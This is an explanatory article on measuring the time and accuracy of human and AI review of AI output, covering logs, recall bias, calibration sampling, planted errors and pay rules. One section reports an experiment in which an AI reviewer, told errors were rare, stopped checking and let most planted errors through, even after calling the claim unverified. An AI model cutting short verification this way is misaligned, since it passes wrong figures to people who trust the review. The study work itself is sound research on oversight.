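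These people were labelling videos, not reviewing AI output. They all worked under the same one-hour limit, so the study can't show whether people misremember how long a whole task took. It does suggest that people can misjudge how they divided their time. If a company asks reviewers whether they spend more time reading reports or checking sources, they may answer incorrectly. The activity most like AI review was annotators looking over their own labels, but the log has no time for it, so its place in the ranking can't be checked.

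### Time outside the window

In that study, the three activities with logged times add up to only about 17 minutes of the hour. The rest went to zooming, stepping through frames, looking at the screen and whatever the annotators did elsewhere. In the survey, 26 of the 40 (65%) said they had consulted the guidelines while working. The paper's discussion gives 68%, which matches the 27 people who used any resource, including printed notes and colleagues. Of the 40, 36 had prepared before starting, most often for five to ten minutes.

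The log records when an annotator suspended the window, which happened eight or nine times per person on average. More experienced annotators did it about 13 times and the others about six. Rechkemmer and colleagues suggest that the experienced annotators were checking the guidelines more often, but could not confirm this from the log, because reading the guidelines and answering a private message look the same in it.

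Software logs also don't show whether a person who has stopped clicking is still working or taking a break, so most use an *idle cut-off*. They treat any gap between two actions that is longer than the cut-off as a break and leave it out, and they count shorter gaps as work.

The analyst's morning shows how much can depend on this rule. If she recalculated the table in a spreadsheet, the review tool's log has a gap from 9:55 to 11:50, although she worked for 70 of those 115 minutes. The log gives 80 minutes for the whole review with a 15-minute cut-off and 195 with a two-hour cut-off. Her active time was 170 minutes, including the 20 minutes she spent reading on her tablet the evening before. No cut-off gives 170, because each one either removes the whole gap or keeps all of it.

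*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) shows both errors. It reports how 13 climate scientists used a tool based on Google's Gemini models to assess the stability of a major system of Atlantic currents. The AI drafted an outline and then the sections, and the scientists checked, corrected and expanded the drafts over 104 versions. Their task is closer to evaluating AI work than labelling videos is, but it mixes checking with writing, and the scientists contributed 58% of the final report's content.

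The tool logged 46 hours and 33 minutes, with a timeout of 15 minutes. A ten-minute phone call would have added ten minutes to the total, while an hour spent proofreading a printout would have added almost nothing. Buck and colleagues acknowledge errors in both directions and call the figure an approximation of the time spent. The concluding section gives some reason to suspect that the tool missed time. In 45 logged minutes, three scientists expanded that section from 498 to 960 words and from 7 to 18 references. They may have known the added papers from earlier sections or done some of the reading elsewhere.

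The participants estimated that comparable work usually takes 100 to 200 person-hours, which would make them two to four times as fast with the tool. But in a survey after the study, 38% of respondents put the speedup at seven times or more. If the logged time is right, the work would then have taken at least 326 hours without the tool. Both figures are judgments of the time saved on the same report by members of the same group, and they are inconsistent. The participants also co-wrote the study.

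A large share of the work can happen outside the tool. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research from before AI assistants were common, which found that programmers interacted with their development software for only 25% of their time. A reviewer who checks everything inside one tool will spend a much higher share of their time in it, and one who phones experts and opens dozens of sources may spend a lower share. A review tool's log is safest to use as a lower limit on active time when the idle cut-off is short, and even then only if nobody keeps clicking in the tool while doing something else.

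### Several agents at once

When a reviewer evaluates several outputs at once, it is difficult to say how much time each one took. Suppose she opens the records of three agent runs at 9:00, moves back and forth between them, and submits all three verdicts at 11:00. Each review has an elapsed time of 120 minutes. Adding them up gives 360 minutes, three times as long as she worked.

If a reviewer works on three runs for 120 minutes and reaches a verdict on each, she takes 40 minutes per run on average. The company needs to divide her time between the runs only if it wants to know whether some kinds take longer to review than others, and any rule for dividing it is partly arbitrary. The company can assign each minute to the run she last clicked on, but she may still be thinking about the previous one. If it splits the time equally instead, it can't detect the difference it wants to measure.

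METR counts each ten-minute window only once, which gives a usable total for the day, although a single message adds ten minutes even if it took 20 seconds to type. The rule doesn't divide a window's time between tasks. This mattered most for the staff member with the largest computed time saving, who averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

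Noted durations have a similar problem. The instruction to count only active time is clear for a person with one task, who leaves out time spent waiting for the agent. A person with several agents works with one while waiting for another, so they have to check the clock at every switch. Some developers in METR's later experiment already found this hard. Someone reviewing several runs would probably stop noting each switch or estimate the split afterwards, which turns a noted duration into a recalled one.

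### Rounding and the direction of error

People round the durations they report, often to 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 45 or 60 minutes. *When task time measurements are not reported by developers*, a post on the blog Shape of Code, examines a log of 7.8 million actions by 144 professional developers in a programming tool. The logged durations show no peaks at those round numbers, and tasks of at least ten minutes didn't start at round times of day either. The tool didn't always record when a task ended, so the analysis needed an idle cut-off and treated a gap of more than ten minutes as the end. A 20-minute gap gave the same pattern. The log has an odd break at ten minutes, which the post doesn't explain.

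Rounding to the nearest quarter of an hour changes one duration by at most seven and a half minutes. In a three-hour review, that is 4%. If review times vary widely, the errors mostly cancel in the average as well. They don't cancel if the reviews are short and similar. When every review takes 20 minutes and reviewers round to the nearest quarter-hour, they all report 15, which is 25% too low. When they report every quarter-hour they have started, they all report 30, which is 50% too high. (Where pay depends on a timer that workers can edit, they may have other reasons to change the number.)

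For recalled durations, the largest comparison with logs concerns leisure. Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2020), in *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?*, surveyed 49,934 people in 15 countries about their Facebook use and matched the answers with the company's server records. Each person answered one of ten questions. These are five of them:

| What the question asked for | Reported too much | Reported too little |
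|---|---|---|
| Hours per day, typed in | 89% | 11% |
| Minutes per day, typed in | 52% | 48% |
| Hours and minutes per day, typed in | 86% | 14% |
| Time per day, multiple choice | 39% | 34% |
| Visits per day, multiple choice | 18% | 49% |

On the whole, people overstated their time and understated their number of visits. Those who typed in hours reported an average of four hours a day, while the servers had recorded 1.3. But people who typed in minutes were almost evenly divided between overestimating and underestimating. Ernala and colleagues suggest that the word "hours" leads people to assume that they spend more than one. So remembered time is not reliably too long, and there is no standard percentage to subtract. People's confidence in their answers had almost no relation to the size of their error.

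The server records also have a strict idle cut-off. When a person switched away or did nothing for more than 30 seconds, the clock stopped at the last action. Someone who watched a two-minute video without touching the screen would have added almost nothing to the recorded time. Time missing from the log may therefore explain part of the apparent overstatement, though probably not the whole gap between four hours and 1.3. Facebook use is also a habit of many short visits, whereas a reviewer who spent Tuesday afternoon on one report has a single event to remember and may estimate its length more accurately.

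Noting events as they happen avoids some errors of memory, but people forget to do it. *Investigating self-reporting behavior in long-term studies (2013)* describes a six-week study in which people noted their use of smartphone apps while their phones logged it. They noted at most 70% of the uses, and less than 40% with some reporting intervals. They also significantly overestimated how long they had used the apps.

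When reviewers leave some reviews out of their notes and overstate how long the others took, the two errors partly cancel in the total time but not in the average. Suppose reviewers note 60% of their reviews and overstate the time each took by 30%. The noted times then add up to 0.6 × 1.3 = 78% of the true total, so a company that relies on this sum underestimates what it spends on review. The average noted time is 30% too high, so if the company multiplies it by the true number of reviews, it overestimates the spending.

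### Correcting a cheap measure with a calibration sample

Recording every review in full is expensive, and Rechkemmer and colleagues warn that filming people at work raises the question of when measurement becomes surveillance. A company can record a small part of the reviews instead. It collects a cheap measure, such as a log or the reviewers' notes, for all reviews. For a random *calibration sample*, it also determines the active time as exactly as it can, for example from screen recordings that the reviewer goes through and explains. It then corrects the cheap average:

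corrected average = cheap average for all reviews × (full average in the sample ÷ cheap average in the sample)

Suppose the log gives an average of 40 minutes for 1,000 reviews. In a random sample of 50, the average is 42 minutes in the log and 63 minutes when all review time is counted, which is 1.5 times as long. Multiplying 40 minutes by 1.5 gives a corrected average of 60 minutes, so the company has spent about 1,000 hours on review instead of the 667 in the log.

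If the corrected log is typically off by 30 minutes for a single review, the corrected average is uncertain by about 30 / √50 = 4.2 minutes, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 52 to 68 minutes. Without the log, the company could use only the average of the 50 recorded reviews. If review times typically differ from their average by 60 minutes, the 95% interval for that average would be twice as wide.

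The gain depends on how closely reported time follows the true time. With the best straight-line correction, the uncertainty is multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the uncertainty by 56%. The best question in the Facebook survey reached 0.42, which would reduce it by only 9%. A company whose reviewers remember their time that poorly would gain little by asking them and would do better to spend the money on a larger recorded sample.

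A correction can also fail because the error depends on the true length of the review. Ernala and colleagues found a significant relation between error and actual use for eight of their ten questions. Suppose that short reviews take 20 minutes, all of them logged, and long reviews take 120 minutes, of which only 60 are logged because more of the work happens outside the tool. With equal numbers of each, the true average is 70 minutes and the log average is 40, so the correction factor is 1.75, which is right for that mix. If 80% of the reviews are long the next year, the log average rises to 52 minutes and the corrected average to 91, but the true average is 100. If only 20% are long, the corrected average is 49 minutes and the true average is 40. The company can avoid this by calculating separate factors for short and long reviews, provided that each group has enough recordings. The common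 factor is even less accurate for single reviews, as it turns a 20-minute review into 35 minutes.

The sample also has to be random, which is difficult to achieve. Becker and colleagues had their shortest recordings labelled first to cover as many as possible, and they warn that this may bias their estimates of how developers spent their time. A company that asks for volunteers, or analyses only the recordings that are easy to follow, will probably get short, tidy reviews with little work outside the tool. Its correction factor will then be too low, and it will underestimate the cost of reviews. Reviews missing from the log altogether need a separate count, because multiplying the average logged time doesn't account for them.

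People may also work differently when they know they are being recorded. Participants in the smartphone study changed how they used their apps just because they had to note their use. A reviewer on camera might skip breaks or open more sources. If only the sample is on camera, the relation between logged and true time may be different for everyone else. One remedy is to record all reviews and choose at random afterwards which recordings to analyse, so that reviewers can't adapt their behaviour to the choice. This limits the amount of analysis but extends the surveillance to everyone. The factor also goes out of date. When a review tool starts opening sources in its own window, the log captures work it used to miss, and the relation between logged and true time also changes when a team starts running several agents at once.

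Even a perfect recording of the analyst's review doesn't show how long she would have taken to write the report herself, so it can't on its own be used to check her estimate of the time saved. To calibrate her estimates, the company would have to define a set of reports first and then randomly choose some for people to write without the agent, as METR did with the developers' issues.

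## Why a review time needs an error rate beside it

Reviewers decide for themselves when to stop, and they can never be sure they have found every error. If an analyst finishes reviewing a market report in 40 minutes instead of 155, the report may have been easy to check, she may know the industry well, or she may have skipped the sources. The recorded time doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Her company can budget 40 minutes for similar reports and similar analysts if the report was easy or she knows the industry, but if she skipped the sources, reviews done the same way will let wrong figures through.

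Partial checks are probably common. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper about agents' summaries of their own work, cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot-checking and quick judgement rather than full review.

### How detection grows with time

The simplest model of a review assumes that the output contains one error and that the reviewer is equally likely to find it in every minute of searching, however long she has already searched. Then:

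chance of having found the error after V minutes = 1 − exp(−V / k)

where k is the mean time it takes to find an error that is present. Over many such reviews, this chance is the detection rate. With k = 30, reviewers find 63% of the errors in 30 minutes, 86% in 60 and 95% in 90. Each half-hour finds 63% of the errors that are still left. Out of a hundred errors, reviewers find 63 in the first half-hour, 23 in the next and only 9 in the one after that.

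In this model, a reviewer needs 69 minutes to find 90% of the errors and 138 minutes to find 99%. The verification time for the same report could therefore be half an hour or more than two hours, depending on the detection rate required. The value of k depends on both the reviewer's skill and the difficulty of the output. In 30 minutes, a reviewer with k = 10 finds 95% of the errors and one with k = 60 finds 39%.

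Lijo takes the formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for a hidden target, and cites B. O. Koopman's 1946 report for the US Navy. The formula describes someone who looks around steadily without knowing where the target is likely to be, but many reviewers work through a list. Suppose one of a report's 60 citations is wrong, and an analyst checks them in order, taking four minutes for each. She has a 50% chance of having found the error after two hours and is certain to have found it after four. Her mean time to find it is about two hours, and for that mean the formula gives a 63% chance after two hours and 86% after four.

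The formula also needs changing when an output contains several errors. If a report has five errors and k = 30 for each, the analyst has a 99% chance of finding at least one within half an hour, but only a 48% chance of finding all five within an hour. She can therefore reject the report long before she has found every error.

Some errors, such as the agent's deletion of a folder in the spreadsheet example, stay hidden however long the reviewer reads the output. If a fifth of errors are of this kind, a reviewer with k = 30 finds 69% of all errors in an hour instead of 86%, and she can never find more than 80% by reading.

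Tiredness makes long reviews less effective than the formula predicts. When the *DeepFact* researchers tried their task themselves, they noticed that their attention fell over long sessions. If k doubles after the first hour, 90 minutes of checking finds 92% of the errors instead of 95%. The researchers also found that annotators working slightly outside their speciality often took longer and made more mistakes, so a longer review isn't necessarily more thorough.

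### When a reviewer stops

Each minute of checking is less likely than the one before to turn up an error, so at some point another minute isn't worth its cost. Lijo works out where that point is for a reviewer who wants to minimise total time, including the time someone later spends dealing with an escaped error. Below a certain error rate, called q†, checking doesn't pay at all. Above it, the best checking time is:

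V = k × ln(q / q†)

where q is the share of outputs that the reviewer expects to contain an error. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and an escaped error costs ten hours later, which makes q† about 0.85%. The table applies this rule to three situations.

| True error rate | Error rate the reviewer expects | Minutes of checking | Detection rate | Outputs accepted with an error |
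|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5% |

If two reviewers expect few errors and only one is right, both spend 0.8 minutes, but the one who is wrong accepts ten times as many faulty outputs. A log can't show this difference, and the detection rate alone can't either, because a low rate does little harm when the AI rarely makes errors. A company therefore also needs to know how often the AI's output is wrong before review.

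The model implies that better AI makes review faster without making the accepted work more accurate, until errors become so rare that the reviewer stops checking. This result assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and can freely choose how long to check. In practice, a reviewer may also stop because a deadline arrives, the pay rewards speed, or more time wouldn't help.

For *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four participants in a 28-hour programming contest. All four wanted to check or adjust AI output before using it. One usually asked the AI for small pieces of code that were easy to review, but accepted larger pieces during the contest. Another, a software engineer working on an unfamiliar data science problem, often couldn't judge whether the output was right. The participants were building software rather than reviewing finished work,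 and nobody timed their checks. Still, their accounts suggest that people can spend little time checking AI output because they lack time or knowledge, not only because they trust it.

### AI reviewers that expected few errors

In October 2026, Lijo reported an experiment on how an expected error rate affects checking. The reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each draft brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, and was either correct or contained one error Lijo had planted, such as two swapped digits or a figure from another company. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's financial statement at a time, and nine lookups covered every line. Lijo measured checking by the number of lookups rather than by time. The reviewer's instructions valued each lookup at 3 minutes of work and each missed error at 10 hours.

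In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 drafts (30%) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught all 12. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts were wrong, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per draft, and none at all for 29 drafts. It missed 9 of the 12 errors, so its detection rate fell from 100% to 25% and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs.

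The reviewer was equally capable in both conditions. Whenever it looked up a line that showed a figure was wrong, it corrected the figure, so it missed errors only because it stopped too early. Lijo also tried telling the reviewer to treat the claimed 3% as unverified, but it still let wrong figures through in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the claim unverified and then checked nothing.

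Another part of the experiment tested the detection curve by fixing the number of lookups. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. An exponential curve fitted these results somewhat better than a straight line, but it predicts about 28%, 62% and 95%, so it is only a rough description. Each observed percentage is also based on just 25 drafts. The stopping rule did less well than the curve, because it predicts that checking increases gradually with the expected error rate. In 96% of the reviews that tested this prediction, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything.

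The experiment comes from a single-author preprint, covers one reviewer model that followed costs written into its instructions, and provides no direct evidence about people. It does show that a false belief about the error rate can by itself make reviews shorter and worse.

### Faster and less accurate work with GPT-4

Human evidence of the same pattern comes from an experiment with consultants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, deliberately chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo gives the results for the three groups, from which the last column follows:

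| Group | Correct answers | Average minutes | Minutes per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 37.7 | 44.6 |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 | 43.8 |
| With GPT-4 and guidance on prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 | 43.7 |

Consultants with GPT-4 and guidance finished 30% sooner than those without AI, but both groups took almost the same time per correct answer, as did consultants with GPT-4 and no guidance. Someone who saw only the completion times would have concluded that the guidance helped.

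These minutes cover the whole task, including understanding the problem, asking GPT-4 for help and producing an answer, so they don't measure review time alone. The results also don't show how often GPT-4's own answer was wrong or how many of its errors the consultants noticed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. Lijo adds that the consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or may have known how unreliable it was and checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had little consequence for them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller with current models.

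### People checking finished AI work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, timed people who only had to check. Twelve employees of a large technology firm looked at finished runs of a web-browsing agent and decided whether its answer to a question was correct. The questions had known answers, and the agent had made its errors by itself. Each person checked four runs in the existing interface, which listed the agent's actions with screenshots, and four in a new one, which also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Half of the answers were wrong. The published percentages and averages imply the counts in this table:

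| Wrong answers | Existing interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average time when missed | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Average confidence when missed (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

In the existing interface, people who missed an error had spent only 19 seconds less than people who caught one. The times within each group varied far more than that, so the length of a single review was almost useless for telling whether the person had found the error. The new interface made people faster and left the detection rate at 54%, but people also became more confident about the errors they missed, so the time saved may not be a real gain in efficiency. With 24 wrong answers per interface, a moderate change in detection could easily have gone unnoticed. A soft limit of five minutes also pushed the times closer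 together, and many participants used the browser to do the task themselves.

In an earlier study by the same team, people caught 39% of wrong answers and took an average of 427 seconds when a flowchart summarised the agent's run. They caught 52% and took an average of 294 seconds when the summary was a short text with links to screenshots. The two summaries came with different questions, which may explain the difference, but taking longer did not guarantee a better check.

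A much larger study found a similarly weak relation between time and accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand and made some wrong. People spent an average of 55 seconds per table whether or not they judged the figure correctly. Total time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy.

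Beck and colleagues found a small effect of time when they accounted for age, attitudes to AI and other differences between people. Those who took longer in total missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. A detection rate therefore also needs a false alarm rate beside it, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error in almost no time. The researchers suggest that slower people may have started to see errors where there were none, or may have rejected figures whenever they were unsure.

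Participants took 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the other seven. They may have learned the task or lost patience, and we can't tell which from the times alone. The researchers also found that people rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the right value after each rejection. As a result, they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. The work required after a rejection can therefore change people's verdicts as well as the time a review takes.

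### Planted errors

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which errors were present. Agreement between reviewers, such as the 71% among GDPval's graders, doesn't establish this, and few real outputs come with an answer key. A common solution is *seeding*, which means planting known errors in some outputs, mixing those outputs with ordinary work, and counting how many of the planted errors reviewers find.

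*DeepFact* planted errors in AI-written research reports by altering real sentences to imitate errors its researchers had seen AI models make. Confirming that each change made the sentence wrong takes much less work than checking a whole report for natural errors. The altered sentences, together with some that the researchers had confirmed as correct, made up a quarter of what the experts judged. The experts' 60.8% accuracy counts both errors caught and correct sentences left alone, so it isn't a detection rate. The project took more than 400 expert-hours in total, but *DeepFact* gives no time per claim to set beside the accuracy.

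Measuring a detection rate precisely requires seeding a fair number of errors. If reviewers find 40 of 50 seeded errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

A more serious problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. At Ericsson, developers put bugs into 15 pieces of code to test an AI reviewer. It found bugs in every piece, but *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes them as relatively easy to catch. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared five AI models on 100 pieces of code with planted bugs and 50 real code changes. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. Part of this drop could come from extra false warnings,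 so the share of bugs found may have fallen less. Both studies tested AI reviewers, and people may not show a gap of the same size.

In the study by Beck and colleagues, how often people caught planted errors depended on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Suppose half of an AI's natural errors are swapped digits and half are misapplied rules. A company that plants only swapped digits would measure a detection rate of 82%, but its reviewers would catch about 57% of the natural errors. The measured rate would be closer to the real one if the company planted each type as often as it occurs naturally.

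Seeding can also change how reviewers behave, because it makes errors more common. Lijo points to research on visual search, in which people often miss rare targets. Reviewers who find a planted error in every fourth output may stay more alert than they would if one output in a hundred were wrong. They may also check more if they know about the test, as the experts in the *DeepFact* study did. Planting fewer errors reduces this problem, but the company then needs many more reviews to measure the detection rate.

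A company can test whether its planted errors are realistic by having someone independently audit a random sample of outputs, then comparing the share of natural errors that the ordinary reviewers caught with the share of planted errors they caught. Lijo planned a comparison with natural errors, but the AI model writing the drafts made none in 140 briefs. If 1% of outputs contain an error, the company has to audit about 5,000 outputs for the sample to include 50 natural errors, and the auditor will miss some of them.

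## How payment changes the time reviewers take

A reviewer who is paid $15 per review earns $15 an hour if she takes 60 minutes and $30 an hour if she takes 30, whether she saves the time by working more efficiently or by leaving half the sources unopened. If she is paid $15 an hour instead, a 60-minute review earns her twice as much as a 30-minute one. The recorded times will probably differ between the two pay schemes, even though the report needs the same checking.

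### What each pay rule does to the records

Some companies also set a *paid-time cap*, the longest time they will pay for, or a *minimum time*, which must pass before a reviewer may submit.

| Pay rule | How a reviewer gains | Likely trace in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee per review | By finishing sooner | Short times |
| Hourly pay | By recording more minutes | Long times, some of them including pauses |
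| Hourly pay with a cap | By recording time up to the cap | Many times at or just below the cap |
| Minimum time | By doing something else until she can submit | Many times at or just above the minimum |

Suppose five reports need 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 minutes of checking, an average of 60. If paid time is capped at 60 minutes and no time is recorded beyond that, the records are 20, 40, 60, 60 and 60, an average of 48. With a minimum of 50 minutes and no cap, they are 50, 50, 60, 80 and 100, an average of 68. Under the cap, a record of 60 minutes can mean that the reviewer had finished, that she carried on unpaid, or that she submitted a verdict with sources still unread. If she also let the two short reviews run to 60 minutes, the average would be correct by coincidence, since only one of the five records would be right.

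Reviewers paid a fixed fee may still take their time if they fear their work will be rejected. Some AI rating projects pay only after a supervisor approves the work, according to *熱門新兼職「給AI打分數」看似輕鬆簡單 教授卻嘆：錢不好賺* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

A fixed fee is also a poor guide to how long the work took, because someone had to guess the time to set it. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), researchers paid people to label sentences from scientific abstracts. They aimed for $10 an hour and assumed a reading speed of 250 words per minute. The resulting fee of about 30 cents per abstract covers 1.8 minutes at that wage. The researchers used other people's times to check that they had paid enough. Their own expert typically took 1.6 minutes, and workers in an earlier study took a median of 1.3. A time inferred from the fee would be 14% longer than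 the expert's and 40% longer than the earlier workers'.

The error can be much larger. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which researchers set a flat fee after a small trial run and paid 168% more than they would have based on the actual average time. The trial had therefore overestimated the time by a factor of 2.7. In another case, workers earned 16% less than the intended wage, so the work took about 19% longer than estimated. Trial runs also rarely test whether the fee itself affects the time. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2023), a review of such trials, found only three articles (1.8%) that reported trying different prices.

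These examples come from data labelling, but people who rate AI answers describe the same problem. Amanda Brown, a biology professor who took on such work, told reporters that fixed-fee projects took far longer than expected, according to World Journal. An estimate of her time based on the fee would be too low.

### A timer that workers can edit

Handshake recruits specialists to train and evaluate AI models. According to its help page, they record their time with a timer in the company's annotation platform, which they pause for breaks. If a worker forgets to pause the timer, it keeps running even after she closes the browser tab. When she submits the task, the timer stops and the platform shows her the total, divided into active and inactive time. She can then edit the recorded time. Handshake doesn't pay for time beyond each task's cap.

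The stored duration is therefore partly a log and partly a self-report, and the worker's pay depends on it. Edits are useful because only the worker can correct the time when she forgets to stop the timer. If she works for 50 minutes and leaves the timer running during a 45-minute lunch, it shows 95 minutes. But if pay is capped at 60 minutes, she is paid for 60 if she leaves the 95 unchanged and only 50 if she corrects it. If she has worked for 80 minutes, she is paid for 60 whether she leaves the figure alone or lowers it to 60 to look faster. Researchers who receive these durations should ask for both the original timer reading and the edited one, although the help page is not evidence that workers misreport their time.

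Some work may be missing from both, because a worker who reaches the cap still has to submit the task and make any revisions Handshake requires afterwards. On projects on an AI lab's own platform, workers report their hours through Hubstaff (a time-tracking program) or a Google form. An average across projects could therefore mix timer readings with hours that workers typed in themselves.

Handshake says its caps reflect the average time needed for similar tasks. Even if a company calculates that average correctly, many tasks will take longer. In the example of the five reports, two need more than the average of 60 minutes. The cap could also shrink if the company recalculated it from records that stop at the old cap. In the example, the first recalculation would lower it from 60 to 48 minutes and the second to 41, even though the reports were no easier to check. Handshake doesn't specify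 which records it uses, and it could avoid the problem by averaging unedited timer readings that run past the cap.

A cap on viewing time removes the variation altogether. Lim and colleagues propose such caps to make pay fairer and more predictable. They showed 30 people photographs of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds and asked them to name the breed. Longer viewing helped less and less, and combining several people's answers still gave good labels under the time limits. But the researchers chose the viewing times, so the experiment didn't measure how long people would have looked without a limit. It also had only ten people per limit, and naming a dog's breed requires far less checking than reviewing a report with 60 citations.

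### Time limits for people who rate AI answers

Evidence that AI raters work under such limits comes mainly from lawsuits and interviews. In December 2024, a former worker named Steve McKinney sued Scale AI, a company that provides training data for language models. Workers in its Outlier division create this data, and some evaluate AI responses. According to New England Biz Law Update (2025), the complaint alleges that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour, then reduced or refused payment for projects that exceeded a time limit, and did not pay for training or preparation. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reports a further allegation that workers had too little time to develop safeguards, which included drafting possible responses to questions about self-harm and violence. These are one plaintiff's claims, and the safeguards work included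 drafting responses, which is different from reviewing them.

A rater who uses the name Victoria gives a similar account in Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Soon after she began working for a leading AI lab through an intermediary, the lab sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. If average times then fell, the lab could easily have concluded that raters had become more efficient. Her account isn't enough to tell whether accuracy fell.

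Reviewers paid by the hour can still rush if managers demand speed. Contractors who reviewed answers from Google's Bard chatbot worked extremely fast for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

Paid hours can also leave out a lot of work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which online platform workers in the Global South spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on the platform, 7.8 of them unpaid. Platform workers may spend unpaid time on training or looking for tasks, so adding all the unpaid hours to recorded review times could overstate how long reviews take. But a company that relies on paid minutes needs to find out what work they leave out.

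Whether a rater's minutes can be used as a review time also depends on what the rater had to do. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* describes one OpenAI task, based on reporting by the news site 404 Media. The rater reads a user's request, summarises it in a sentence and compares four answers. She then notes at least three ways the answers do or don't match the behaviour expected of the model, scores each answer from 1 to 7 and justifies her choice in writing. One rater reported earning more than $50 an hour. Even an accurate timer would record only grading time for this task, unless the rater also checked the answers for errors.

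### Raters who use AI themselves

A rater who wants to finish sooner can ask an AI model for the scores and the written reasons. Schwartz (2026) claims in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* that some of OpenAI's raters "cheated with AI". This claim doesn't show how common the practice is. To estimate that, a company would need something like screen recordings of randomly chosen sessions.

Recorded time isn't a reliable sign of AI use. Suppose a proper comparison of four answers takes 20 minutes, but a rater needs only 4 minutes to copy them into a chatbot and submit what it writes. If she is paid a fixed fee, her record may show 4 minutes, as it would for a careless or exceptionally fast rater. If she is paid by the hour, she can let the timer run to 20 minutes, and her review will look careful. Written reasons don't show that she did the comparison herself either, because the chatbot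 can supply them.

Four minutes may be how long the rater spent, but it isn't how long a person needs to check the answers. If the company is paying for human judgment, it is instead getting the output of a model it could have run itself. That model may also make the same mistakes as the one under review. Planted errors may not expose raters who rely on a chatbot, because a good chatbot may find them. The AI code reviewers described earlier did much better on planted bugs than on real ones, so these raters could pass such a test and still miss real errors.

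### What happened when researchers changed the pay

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) randomly assigned workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to different pay rules and measured their time and accuracy. The workers looked at graphs of stars' brightness and marked dips that a passing planet might have caused. Some graphs contained simulated dips, so the researchers knew what the workers should find. In the main round, 356 people examined more than 17,000 graphs.

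| Pay rule | Seconds per graph | Dips found | Marks that were correct | Time inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21.4 | 45.4% | 66.0% | 9.7% |
| 1.97 cents per mark | 28.0 | 48.5% | 63.5% | 10.1% |
| 8 cents per minute | 34.7 | 49.7% | 71.3% | 14.9% |

People marked dips in graphs of telescope data, a task that resembles searching AI output for errors, with simulated dips serving as planted errors. Those paid by the minute took 62% longer per graph than those paid a fixed fee per graph, found somewhat more of the dips and marked fewer false ones. At the rates used, each graph cost 4.6 cents with pay by the minute and 3.3 cents with the fixed fee. On the hardest graphs, people paid the fixed fee found the smallest share of dips.

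Some of the extra time under pay by the minute may have been padding. Mao and colleagues counted a worker as inactive after 30 seconds without an action, and ended the session after three minutes. Inactivity took up roughly 5 seconds per graph with pay by the minute and 2 seconds with a fixed fee, so it explains about 3 of the 13 extra seconds. This estimate is rough, like any based on an idle cut-off. They also prevented workers from moving on within five seconds, since those with a fixed fee could otherwise have clicked through the graphs and collected the money.

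The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier round, people paid by the minute took 27.5 seconds per graph and people paid a fixed fee took 24.9, a difference of only 10%. The fixed fee was higher in that round, but the rate per minute was 8 cents in both. People paid by the minute still took 26% longer in the later round than in the earlier one, so something other than the pay rule must have changed. The first round had a reputation for paying well in workers' online forums, which may have attracted different people to the later one.

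A higher fixed fee may not make reviewers more careful. In two other experiments on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. People who received more also thought their work was worth more, so the higher pay didn't motivate them further. But a quota, under which workers received money only after completing a set of tasks, produced better work for less pay than a fee for each task.

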